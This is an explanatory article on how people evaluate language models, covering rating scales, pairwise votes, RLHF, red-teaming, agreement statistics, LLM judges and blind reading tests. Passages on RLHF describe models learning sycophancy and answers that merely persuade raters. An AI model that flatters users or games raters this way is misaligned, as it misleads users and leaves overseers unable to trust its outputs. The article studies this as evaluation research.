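# Human evaluation and manual probing of language models, and whether they stay reliable as models improve

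## How people judge language models

Human evaluation of language models means having people read what a model writes and judge how good it is. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, the question or instruction a user types in. People judge these models in two main ways. In rating, a rater scores a model's output or compares it with another output. In manual probing, a tester writes prompts by hand to find out where a model fails. AI companies use both to rank models, decide whether to release them and train new ones. They also rely heavily on automatic tests, but much of what people want from a model, such as a clear explanation or sound advice, can't be checked by a simple program.

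### Five ways to rate an answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange that can serve as a running example. A user asks for three examples of how bond purchases by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, affect daily life. The model Vicuna-13B replied with a tidy numbered list on interest rates, inflation and employment, but its first item wrongly stated that bond buying may push up the rates on mortgages, car loans and credit cards. Buying bonds raises their price and lowers their yield, which tends to make borrowing cheaper. An invented second answer is plain but correct: "Loans get cheaper. Prices may rise. Hiring may pick up." How well each answer does depends on the rater and the format.

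The simplest format is a score on a scale. A rater reads one answer and gives it a number from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 (a Likert scale), or from 0 to 100. Someone who knows no economics might give the fluent answer 6 out of 7 and the plain one 4, while an economist might give them 3 and 5. The evaluator then averages the scores over many answers and raters, and ranks models by the result. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) pointed out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that this average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and one rater's 4 as equal to another's, though a strict rater and a lenient one may use different parts of the scale. The survey *Text Generation* (2024) notes that a score alone doesn't show which sentence the rater objected to.

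In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, so raters don't have to decide what a score of 4 means. In a typical set-up, described in *Style Over Substance* (2023), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a question and two answers without the models' names. They had to wait 20 seconds before choosing one answer or declaring a tie. Other evaluators also record how strong the preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into one score per language model.

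The answer that wins a comparison may still be wrong, because the rater only judges it better than the alternative. In the bond example, a rater who misses the error will probably pick the fluent list, and the recorded vote will look the same as any other. A model can also win more than half of its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky observe.

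Error marking comes from machine translation. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, had raters highlight every error in a translation, label each one minor or major, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. For the bond answers, a rater who knows the subject would mark the claim about rising rates as a major error and might mark the plain answer's curt style as a minor one. Under an older protocol, in which trained experts also sort each error by type, a common formula subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so the plain answer would score −1 and the other −5. The formula ignores length, so a long text loses more points than a short one of equal quality. Partly for that reason, Kocmi and colleagues used the raters' own final scores, given with the highlights still in view.

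A correct/incorrect verdict is less detailed, but it makes raters' mistakes easy to count. Evaluators can compare it with the ground truth, a verdict established by a more reliable method than the rating being tested. They can then calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Yes-or-no judgements can also cover more than correctness. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters flag whether an output failed to follow the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. They dropped a general flag for "potentially harmful" output because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

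A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that legal experts wrote for 30 tasks from commercial law practice. Each rubric awards points for elements of structure, style and substance, and subtracts points for invented facts or irrelevant material. A rubric for the bond question might give 2 points for stating that loan rates tend to fall, 1 for each of two other correct effects, 1 for explaining the effects, and −3 for a false claim. The fluent answer then earns 0 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 and the plain one 2 + 2 = 4. If the first criterion were only "mentions loan rates" and there were no penalty, the fluent answer would win by 5 to 4. With a rubric, much of the expertise comes from the person who wrote the criteria instead of the person who marks, and an answer may lose no points for an error that the writer did not foresee.

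### Who the raters are and what their ratings are for

Many raters are crowdworkers, people recruited from the general public and paid by the task. Evaluators usually filter them by track record. *Style Over Substance*, for example, admitted only workers who had completed more than 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%. Companies that train models often want a steadier workforce. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

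Users also rate answers, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two replies from a chatbot. Some vote on Arena, a public website for comparing models. Users know what they wanted from a prompt, whereas hired raters have to infer it, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a rater infers can differ from what the user intended. However, users often ask a question because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong one.

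Expert raters have training in the subject, and they are expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the time lawyers spent on roughly 3,000 judgements at about $48,500, counting some of it at $1,000 an hour.

Human ratings are used to rank models and to help decide whether to release them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT at the time. It ran automatic evaluations alongside "vibe checks", in which in-house experts spent time talking to the new model. It then ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old, and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their preferences. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says AI labs still use human comparison for qualities that automatic tests cannot measure. Labs also use outside testers. For example,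 Anthropic's 2026 release assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 cited testing by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The most far-reaching use of human judgments is in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Raters then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. They then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher predicted rewards.

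A model can therefore learn its raters' mistakes. If raters keep choosing answers like the fluent one about bonds, the reward model learns to favour polish over accuracy. If they choose answers that flatter them, the result may be sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is unclear how much human raters still shape the latest models, because the balance of human and AI feedback behind them is unknown, according to Lambert's textbook.

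### Manual probes, benchmarks and red-teaming

A manual probe is a prompt that someone writes by hand to reveal what a model can or cannot do. An example is asking a chatbot how bond purchases affect mortgages when you already know the answer. Many users try out models this way on their own tasks and call it vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines vibe-testing as testing in which users personalize both what they ask and how they judge the reply. A tester picks the task, its difficulty and how vague to leave the request, then judges the reply on correctness, clarity, tone or fit with their own work. Two testers can give the same prompt to two models, find both answers correct, and still prefer different models.

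The designers of a fixed benchmark settle these matters in advance. Every model gets the same questions, and often a program marks the replies against an answer key. Anyone can repeat the test and compare the scores. But Lambert explains in the lecture that once models answer nearly every question correctly, they miss only the hardest questions and those with errors in the answer key, so the scores no longer separate one model from another. A person probing by hand can still invent a new question or follow a suspicious reply with a sharper one. Three bad answers prove that a fault exists, but a handful of probes can't show how often users will encounter it.

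An LLM judge is a large language model that replaces the human rater. Zheng and colleagues describe three arrangements: the judge chooses between two answers, grades a single answer, or grades an answer with the help of a reference solution. Evaluators can combine an LLM judge with manual probing by having a person write the questions and the judge grade the answers. A judge can be fooled in the same way as a person. In the exchange about bonds, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the judge and called the answer with the false claim about loan rates accurate.

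Red-teaming is organised probing that aims to make a model behave badly. The name comes from war games, in which a red team played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan, and it reached AI through computer security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024) adopts that definition and adds that the tester's adversarial intent separates red-teaming from ordinary use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, how to structure it or how to assess the results.

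Red-teamers often collect their prompts into datasets that others reuse, and the choice of prompts limits what anyone can find. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, note that most of these datasets are in English, so harms in other languages may go unexamined. The datasets also differ on what counts as a failure. In one, harm means a breach of the model's own safety constraints. In another, it means anything on a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm.

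### Reliability, validity and coverage

Reliability is whether raters agree with each other, and with themselves when asked again. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually report agreement beyond what guessing would give. Validity is whether a rating tracks the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea of validity to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can verify directly.

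Ratings can be reliable without being valid. If ten raters all prefer the fluent answer about bonds, they agree perfectly, but they have all picked the answer with the error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) separates random measurement errors from systematic ones. Hiring more raters averages out random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share.

Reliability is also much easier to check than validity, since it takes only a second rating. Checking validity requires an independent measure of quality, and Yang and colleagues describe two ways to get one. If the questions have verifiable answers, the researcher can pair a correct output with an incorrect one and see whether raters pick the correct one. If not, the researcher can produce outputs that are better or worse by design and see whether the ratings match the intended order. The second method depends on how well the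 outputs are designed, because answers made worse on purpose may not have the same flaws as real ones.

Coverage is how much of a model's faulty behaviour a set of tests reveals. It is hard to measure directly because nobody has a full list of a model's faults. Researchers can instead plant known faults and count how many of them testers find, or wait to see which faults users run into after release.

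### How better models could make human judgement worse

Human evaluation could become less reliable as models improve if the differences between them become too small to see. Most raters agree when one answer is plainly better, but when two are nearly equal, agreement falls towards chance. Rating scales can even reverse the order of two models. Suppose a rater values answers between 0 and 5 and rounds up to a whole number. Every answer from model X is worth 2.9 and gets a 3. Half of model Y's answers are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. Model X is better on average, 2.9 against 2.6, yet model Y has the higher mean score, 3.5 against 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that this kind of rounding can reverse a ranking, but only when the two models are within a point of each other.

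This may do little harm. If two answers are equally good, votes should split, and if one is slightly better, more votes will reveal the difference. Differences between models may also show up elsewhere. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline benchmark scores were nearly the same, but according to Lambert, people told the models apart by using them on long tasks. A worse possibility is that raters choose between two good answers by length or tone. They would then agree as often as before, but their votes would no longer measure which answer is better.

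As models improve, human ratings could become less valid if the remaining errors are ones raters cannot detect. For example, if 20 of 100 answers are wrong and raters notice 15 of the errors, they accept the other 5, a false positive rate of 25%. If developers then fix 14 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, raters accept 5 of the 6 remaining wrong answers, and the rate rises to 83%. Raters now miss a much larger share of the wrong answers, although their ability has not changed. Users are no worse off, since raters miss the same five errors as before. RLHF could make the problem worse, because training on raters' choices removes the faults they see and may reward answers that merely persuade them. However, better models might write answers that are easier to check, and raters can have more time, more expertise or the help of another model.

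Coverage could fall if failures become too rare to find by hand. A tester who tries 200 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use has an 87% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000, the chance is 2%, though a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would still produce 10,000 such failures daily. But good testers choose prompts that target suspected weaknesses, and these may easily trigger a fault that is rare in ordinary use. Whether coverage falls therefore depends on whether testers can still guess where models are weak as the models change.

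## The statistics of agreement and comparison

Some of the ways better models could weaken human judgement are statistical, and would appear even if raters stayed just as careful. A few formulas show how large these effects are and which of them an evaluator can fix by collecting more ratings.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 answers as good or bad, and their verdicts match on 80. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than luck that is:

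kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave their usual share of "good" verdicts at random. If each calls half the answers good, both would say "good" on 25% of answers (0.5 × 0.5) and "bad" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80% of answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

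Now let the answers improve, so that each rater calls 80% or 90% of them good, while their verdicts still match on 80 answers out of 100:

| Share each rater calls good | Both say good | Both say bad | They disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 70 | 10 | 20 | 68% | 0.375 |
| 90% | 80 | 0 | 20 | 82% | −0.11 |

In the bottom row, each rater rejected 10 answers, but no two raters rejected the same answer. They agreed as often as in the top row only because nearly all the answers were good.

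Real data can show the same drop. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who gave 60 eyes a yes-or-no rating and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. 52 of the 53 matches were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that 27 matches were "yes" and 26 were "no", agreement stayed at 88% but kappa rose to 0.77.

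The table holds agreement fixed, which isn't quite the same as holding the raters fixed. So suppose instead that each rater misjudges 10% of answers, good or bad, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of answers whatever the model's quality. If half the answers are really good, kappa is 0.64. If 90% are good it is 0.39, and if 98% are good it is 0.12. The raters are exactly as accurate as before, but there are fewer bad answers for them to agree on. (Independent mistakes can't push kappa below zero. The bottom row of the table requires raters who object to different answers more often than luck would produce.)

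A low kappa therefore doesn't show that raters have become careless. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces the paradox to two causes, a very common outcome or a rater who leans towards one verdict, and kappa alone doesn't show which is responsible. Some statisticians prefer other measures, such as AC1, which stayed close to the raw agreement in a case from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* where kappa turned negative. But in that case, as in the bottom row of the table, every match was on the same verdict, so a high score would hide that the raters never agreed on the rarer one. For anyone using raters to find rare faults, the low kappa is a justified warning. Publishing the counts, as in the table, is better than relying on either index.

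Kappa handles only two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with scales, and it starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how much two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings would differ on average. On a scale, researchers can square the differences, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Suppose one rater gives three answers 5, 2 and 4, and another gives them 4, 2 and 5. Alpha is 0.17 if every mismatch counts the same, but 0.82 with squared differences, because both mismatches are only one point. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.80 before they rely on data, and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Alpha has the same weakness as kappa, and comes to 0.60, 0.38 and −0.11 for the three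 rows of the table.

### The case against averaging ratings

Squaring the differences between ratings treats the points on the scale as evenly spaced, and so does averaging the ratings. In a survey that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite, 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and only one justified it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky base their objection partly on uneven spacing and rounding, and partly on the economic theory of choice.

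Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a language model as a lottery whose prizes are the texts it might write. A rating estimates how much the rater values one text, called its utility, and the average rating estimates the expected utility of the whole lottery. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that ranking lotteries by expected utility matches a person's preferences only if those preferences obey four axioms. One of them, independence, requires that a person who prefers model X to model Y still prefers X after the same third lottery is mixed equally into both. Offensive text can violate this axiom. A company may prefer X to Y, but if both start to swear at customers now and then, it can use neither and no longer cares which is better, even though the average ratings would still put X ahead.

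Averaging scores across raters can also hide which model most of them prefer. Suppose two raters keep their scores between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, and a third uses the full range. The first two each put model X ahead by 5 points, and the third puts model Y ahead by 40. On average Y wins by 10 points, although most raters prefer X. That would be fair if the third rater cared eight times as much, but the gap may only reflect a habit of using extreme scores. If all three rate both models, a rater's leniency towards both cancels out, but a difference in spread does not. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose a continuous scale with a reference text at each end, so that the best and worst scores mean the same thing to every rater. This is feasible in translation but not in story writing, because nobody can supply the best possible short story.

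For open-ended writing, they propose that each rater read several outputs from both models and then estimate the percentage chance that one model is the better writer, instead of averaging ratings. In their test, 90 crowdworkers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers expected five results: each larger model would beat the next smaller one, people would beat the smallest model, and people would tie with the largest. The new method produced all five results, while average ratings produced only two.

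This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the average ratings still put the four GPT-3 models in the right order, although two of the three gaps were not statistically significant. The right order was also an assumption, based on model size and earlier research. Each rater saw only five stories per model, too few to notice that a model occasionally writes a very bad one. The theoretical objections hold regardless of the test, and they matter most when two models are close, because a small distortion can then reverse their order.

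### From votes to scores

Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of how people use a scale, but turning them into a ranking requires an assumption of its own. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, the odds are 3 to 2, so A should win 60% of votes. In general:

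P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at 3 to 2, A should beat C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C directly.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where strength = 10^(score/400). Substituting this into the formula and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A gives:

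P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If A's score is 400 points higher than B's, the odds are 10 to 1 in A's favor. A 70-point gap gives odds of 3 to 2. The odds depend only on the gap, so adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change them.

Analysts choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The probability of the whole record is the product of the predicted probabilities of the individual votes. Setting the derivative of its logarithm with respect to each model's score to zero shows that the model's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. With three or more models, no general formula gives the solution, so a computer adjusts the scores in rounds until this condition holds.

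A single score per model can't represent every pattern of preference. Suppose raters prefer model A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for tone, each by 60% to 40% over the same number of votes. The best fit gives all three models the same score, so it wrongly predicts a tie for each pair.

### How many votes a small gap needs

By the formula, a model that leads by 15 points should win 52.2% of votes, and one that leads by 2 points should win 50.3%. Both gaps occurred in early September, when the first-place model led the tenth by 15 points and the second by 2, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up of Arena scores by the Chinese news site IT之家.

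With n votes between two closely matched models, the observed win rate typically misses the true one by about 0.5/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 votes. A conventional test declares a difference between equal models only 5% of the time. For it to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the margin over 50% must be about 2.8 times the typical error. This gives:

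votes needed = (2.8 × 0.5 / margin)² = 1.96 / margin²

The margin for a 15-point gap is 0.02158, so detecting it takes about 4,200 votes. A 2-point gap is 7.5 times smaller, with a margin of 0.002878, and takes about 237,000 votes, or 56 times as many. These figures assume that every vote compares the two models directly, though on a leaderboard votes comparing either one with other models also help to place them.

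Human votes can rank two similar models correctly even when each rater is barely better than chance and agreement between raters is low. If each vote has a 52.2% chance of going to the better model, two raters who see the same pair will agree just 50.1% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed coins. Yet 4,200 such votes will probably identify the better model. A difference too small to detect with the available votes usually matters little, because a model that wins 503 of 1,000 comparisons is, for most purposes, tied with its rival.

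### Random error and shared bias

Suppose next that raters sometimes vote for the wrong answer through haste or misreading. Call the probability of such an error e, and let it be the same whichever model deserves to win. A model that should win a share w of votes now wins w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e, and rearranging gives:

observed margin = (1 − 2e) × true margin

If e is 0.3, the margin shrinks to 0.4 of its true size, and the votes needed grow by a factor of 1/0.4², or 6.25. The 15-point gap now takes about 26,000 votes and the 2-point gap about 1.5 million. As long as e is below 0.5, though, the better model still comes out ahead once there are enough votes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, simulated a similar case on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their judge, which gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked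 a wrong one at random, still ranked the models almost perfectly.

A bias that raters share is far more damaging. Suppose one model is more accurate and deserves its 52.2%, but its rival always writes the more polished answer, and 5% of raters vote for polish whatever the content. The accurate model now gets 95% of 52.2%, or 49.6%, and loses. After 1,000 votes the result would still look like a tie. After a million, the typical random error is only 0.05 percentage points, and the vote shows almost beyond doubt that the wrong model is better. The expected squared error has two parts:

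expected squared error = bias² + (variance of one vote / number of votes)

More votes shrink only the second part.

As leading models draw closer together, a smaller bias is enough to reverse their order. If the less accurate model gives more polished answers, it can overcome a 15-point Elo gap when about 4.1% of raters vote for polish regardless of accuracy, and a 2-point gap when about 0.6% do. If the two models are equally polished, the bias cancels and the ranking survives. Polish is a bias only if the vote is supposed to measure accuracy. If the aim is to find out which answers people like, those votes are good data.

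### Correcting a biased judge

An evaluator can remove a shared bias only with some independent knowledge of the truth. Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, the raters reject 24% of its answers (0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). If developers cut the model's errors to 2%, the raters reject 11.4%. The model is wrong a tenth as often, but its measured failure rate has only roughly halved, and about six in seven of the remaining rejections are of correct answers.

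If you know both error rates, you can reverse the calculation and recover the true 2%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They estimate a judge's error rates on a small set of answers with trusted human labels, then apply the judge to a much larger set and add a margin for the uncertainty in those estimates. Their judges are language models, but the same algebra applies to human judges.

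The correction becomes unreliable when failures are rare. With 100 trusted labels and a 2% failure rate, about 98 of the labelled answers are correct. They give the judge's 10% rate of rejecting correct answers to within about 3 percentage points, which leads to an error of about 4 points in the final failure rate. The 100 labels alone would give the failure rate to within 1.4 points, so ignoring the judge would be better here. Feng and colleagues prove that the judge's labels help only when the judge is good enough. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method they tried did worse than an ideal test given the judge's error rates in advance.

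According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluation pipelines treat an LLM judge's verdicts as ground truth or adjust them by rule of thumb.

### What a weaker judge can save

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's scores can need correction even when the judge has high agreement with the truth. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right plus 10 more. The judge marks the models' answers against its own, so each extra correct answer counts as an error. A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B answered more questions correctly. More generally, if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of outputs, the bias in its scores can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. A judge with 90% agreement can therefore guarantee the right order only for models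 more than 20 percentage points apart.

Some ground truth is therefore necessary, and Dorner and colleagues asked how much of it a judge could replace. In their set-up, each output has a true score of 1 or 0, and the judge also gives it a 1 or a 0. The evaluator has true scores for a small random sample and the judge's scores for as many outputs as they like, and wants an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of the model's average true score. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's average true score, the judge's labels help at most as much as doubling the ground-truth sample. An evaluator who would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge therefore still needs at least 500 with it, however many outputs the judge labels.

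The proof starts from the natural way to combine the two kinds of label, which is to average the judge's scores over the large set and add the average difference between the true and judge's scores in the small sample. This correction cancels the judge's bias. The best weighting between this estimate and the plain average of the true scores removes the part of the variation in true scores that the judge's scores predict. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variation remains, so n true labels combined with the judge's scores can give the same precision as up to n/(1 − ρ²) true labels alone. Dorner and colleagues then use the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can do better with the same data.

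What remains is to show that ρ² can't exceed one half. The paper has a long proof by cases and a shorter one for a more general result, which runs as follows:

1. Replace each of the judge's verdicts with r, the share of outputs given that verdict that are truly correct. The variation the judge leaves unexplained is the average of r(1 − r).
2. If you guessed whether each output was correct by drawing "correct" with probability r, you would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice that amount.
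3. Let b be the model's true score. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, these guesses are wrong at least as often as the model is, which is a share 1 − b of the time. The unexplained variation is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
4. The total variation in true scores is b(1 − b). Dividing, the unexplained fraction is at least 1/(2b), and each true label does the work of at most 2b labels. Since b is at most 1, this never exceeds two.

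For example, if 90 of 100 answers are correct and a judge makes 10 mistakes, the judge is most useful when it catches all 10 wrong answers and also rejects 10 correct ones. All 80 accepted answers are then correct, while each of the 20 rejected ones is equally likely to be right or wrong. The judge leaves 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the total variance of 0.09 unexplained, so each true label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. Most judges save fewer labels. One that approves 90% of the answers at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no bias on average, but saves no labels. Its kappa with the truth is zero, which shows that the judge is useless despite its high raw agreement.

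Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings for 2024 models on two benchmarks and found savings above a factor of two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

The theorem applies to any cheap judge, including people. If the majority vote of a group of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they are judging, collecting more of their votes can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

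The cap of two assumes that judging is about as hard as answering, which is often false. Checking a solution to a puzzle, for example, can be much easier than finding one. In general, the cap is two divided by the ratio of the judge's errors to the model's, so a judge who makes half as many errors as the model could make each true label worth up to four. The cap also assumes that the evaluator samples outputs at random and knows nothing about the judge beforehand. An evaluator who already knew the judge's exact error rates for the model in question would need no new true labels, but those rates can change from one model to the next.

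The theorem fits pairwise votes less well, because a model's score is its win rate, which is near 50% against an equal opponent. A judge who agrees with experts 85% of the time exceeds that rate, so the theorem's cap of two doesn't apply. Even so, if the judge's errors favor both models equally, each expert label is worth only 1.96 labels. At 95% agreement, it would be worth 5.3.

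## Blind reading tests with crowdworkers and experts

In a blind reading test, people judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them. In some tests readers guess the author, and in others they rate the quality of the text. The experimenter knows who wrote every text, so guesses are easy to score. But if readers can't tell a model's text from a person's, either the two are equally good or the readers are missing a difference, and the score alone doesn't show which.

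### Guessing the author

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 with 780 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words, some written by people and some by one of the two models. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes. Workers rated each passage as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine, then explained their choice or suggested how to make the text seem more human.

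Readers in the GPT-2 group correctly identified texts as human or machine-written 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% in the GPT-3 group, which is no better than chance. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%. The GPT-3 group judged nearly two-thirds of all the texts to be human, and they were about as confident as the GPT-2 group, choosing "definitely" for half their answers. They attributed 36% of GPT-3's stories to a machine, but the published figures imply that they also attributed about 40% of the human-written stories to one.

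Agreement between evaluators also fell, but it was already very low. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.10 for GPT-2, depending on the type of text, and between 0.00 and 0.05 for GPT-3.

The explanations suggest that readers relied on the wrong features of the text. Clark and colleagues sorted the points made in 150 responses about GPT-3 and found that about 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, while only 25% concerned what the text said. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. One reader wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer", although GPT-3's grammar was good. Readers also used the same feature, such as a formal tone, to justify opposite verdicts.

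Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new readers of GPT-3's text. Accuracy was 52% after written advice to ignore grammar and look for repetition and false facts, 55% after three practice passages with answers and explanations, and 53% after three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text. Only the improvement to 55% was statistically significant, and not for stories, news or recipes taken separately. After the practice passages, half of the points readers made were about content, twice the earlier share, but their accuracy remained low.

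In *RoFT*, an online game by Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020), crowdworkers read a news article one sentence at a time and said when they thought a machine had taken over from the human writer. Their scores didn't improve over ten rounds, even though the game showed them the true boundary after each one. The top 5% of workers averaged 3.34 points out of 5, and the bottom 5% averaged 0.35. Some of that spread must be luck, since most workers played only ten rounds, and some may be differences in effort, since workers were paid the same for right and wrong answers.

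### Marking errors instead of guessing

Crowdworkers did find differences between GPT-3's text and people's when asked to mark specific problems. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, paid each worker $40 to take a training course and test, and kept those who scored at least 90 out of 100. The workers then read single paragraphs of news without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They highlighted each problem, chose one of ten types, such as repetition or self-contradiction, rated its severity and explained it. Ten workers marked each paragraph.

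In the main comparison, GPT-3 made fewer factual, commonsense and coherence errors than GPT-2, and people made the fewest. People's writing had the most of two other problems, technical jargon and claims that a reader would have to look up.

Ten workers per paragraph found far more faults than one would have. A single worker highlighted only 15% of the text that the other nine had collectively marked as incoherent, and 2% of what they had marked as commonsense errors. If one reader has a 15% chance of noticing a fault, there is an 80% chance that at least one of ten independent readers will notice it. Clark and colleagues' readers worked alone, with a few minutes' training at most.

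The two experiments also used different text, so their different results can't be attributed to the method alone. A language model picks each word partly at random, and the user can set how random the choice is. Dou and colleagues' main comparison used a more random setting than Clark and colleagues did, and more randomness tends to produce more mistakes. GPT-3's ranking depended partly on its settings. With the best ones Dou and colleagues tried, its paragraphs had as few marked errors as people's, but with the worst, they had more than the largest GPT-2 model's.

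### The earlier dispute over machine translation

Researchers in machine translation had already argued over the same problem. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its Chinese–English system had reached "human parity", because bilingual crowdworkers who rated one sentence at a time scored its translations about as highly as professional translators' work.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed the same translations to professional translators, who chose between the human and the machine version or declared a tie. The translators preferred the human version in 86 of 189 untied choices (46%) when judging how well isolated sentences conveyed the original meaning, and in 104 of 178 (58%), a statistically significant majority, when judging whole documents. In one article, the machine had translated an app's name in three different ways,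 as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", which a reader who sees only one of those sentences can't notice.

All these raters were professionals, but they also needed enough text to detect the difference in meaning. However, the result for single sentences is weak evidence that the translations were equal, because a test with 189 choices has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the preference is about 60% to 40% or stronger.

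Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations on the same scale of 0 to 6, with the rest of the document in view. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation system first and the two human translations second and seventh out of ten. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second. For English to German, the crowdworkers' average scores ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The professionals gave three ratings per sentence and the crowdworkers one, but fewer ratings would make the averages noisier, not closer together.

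For English to German, crowdworkers and professionals both put two human translations at the top. But crowdworkers ranked another human translation fifth, behind two machine translations, while professionals ranked it third. Its translators had deliberately paraphrased as freely as they could, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

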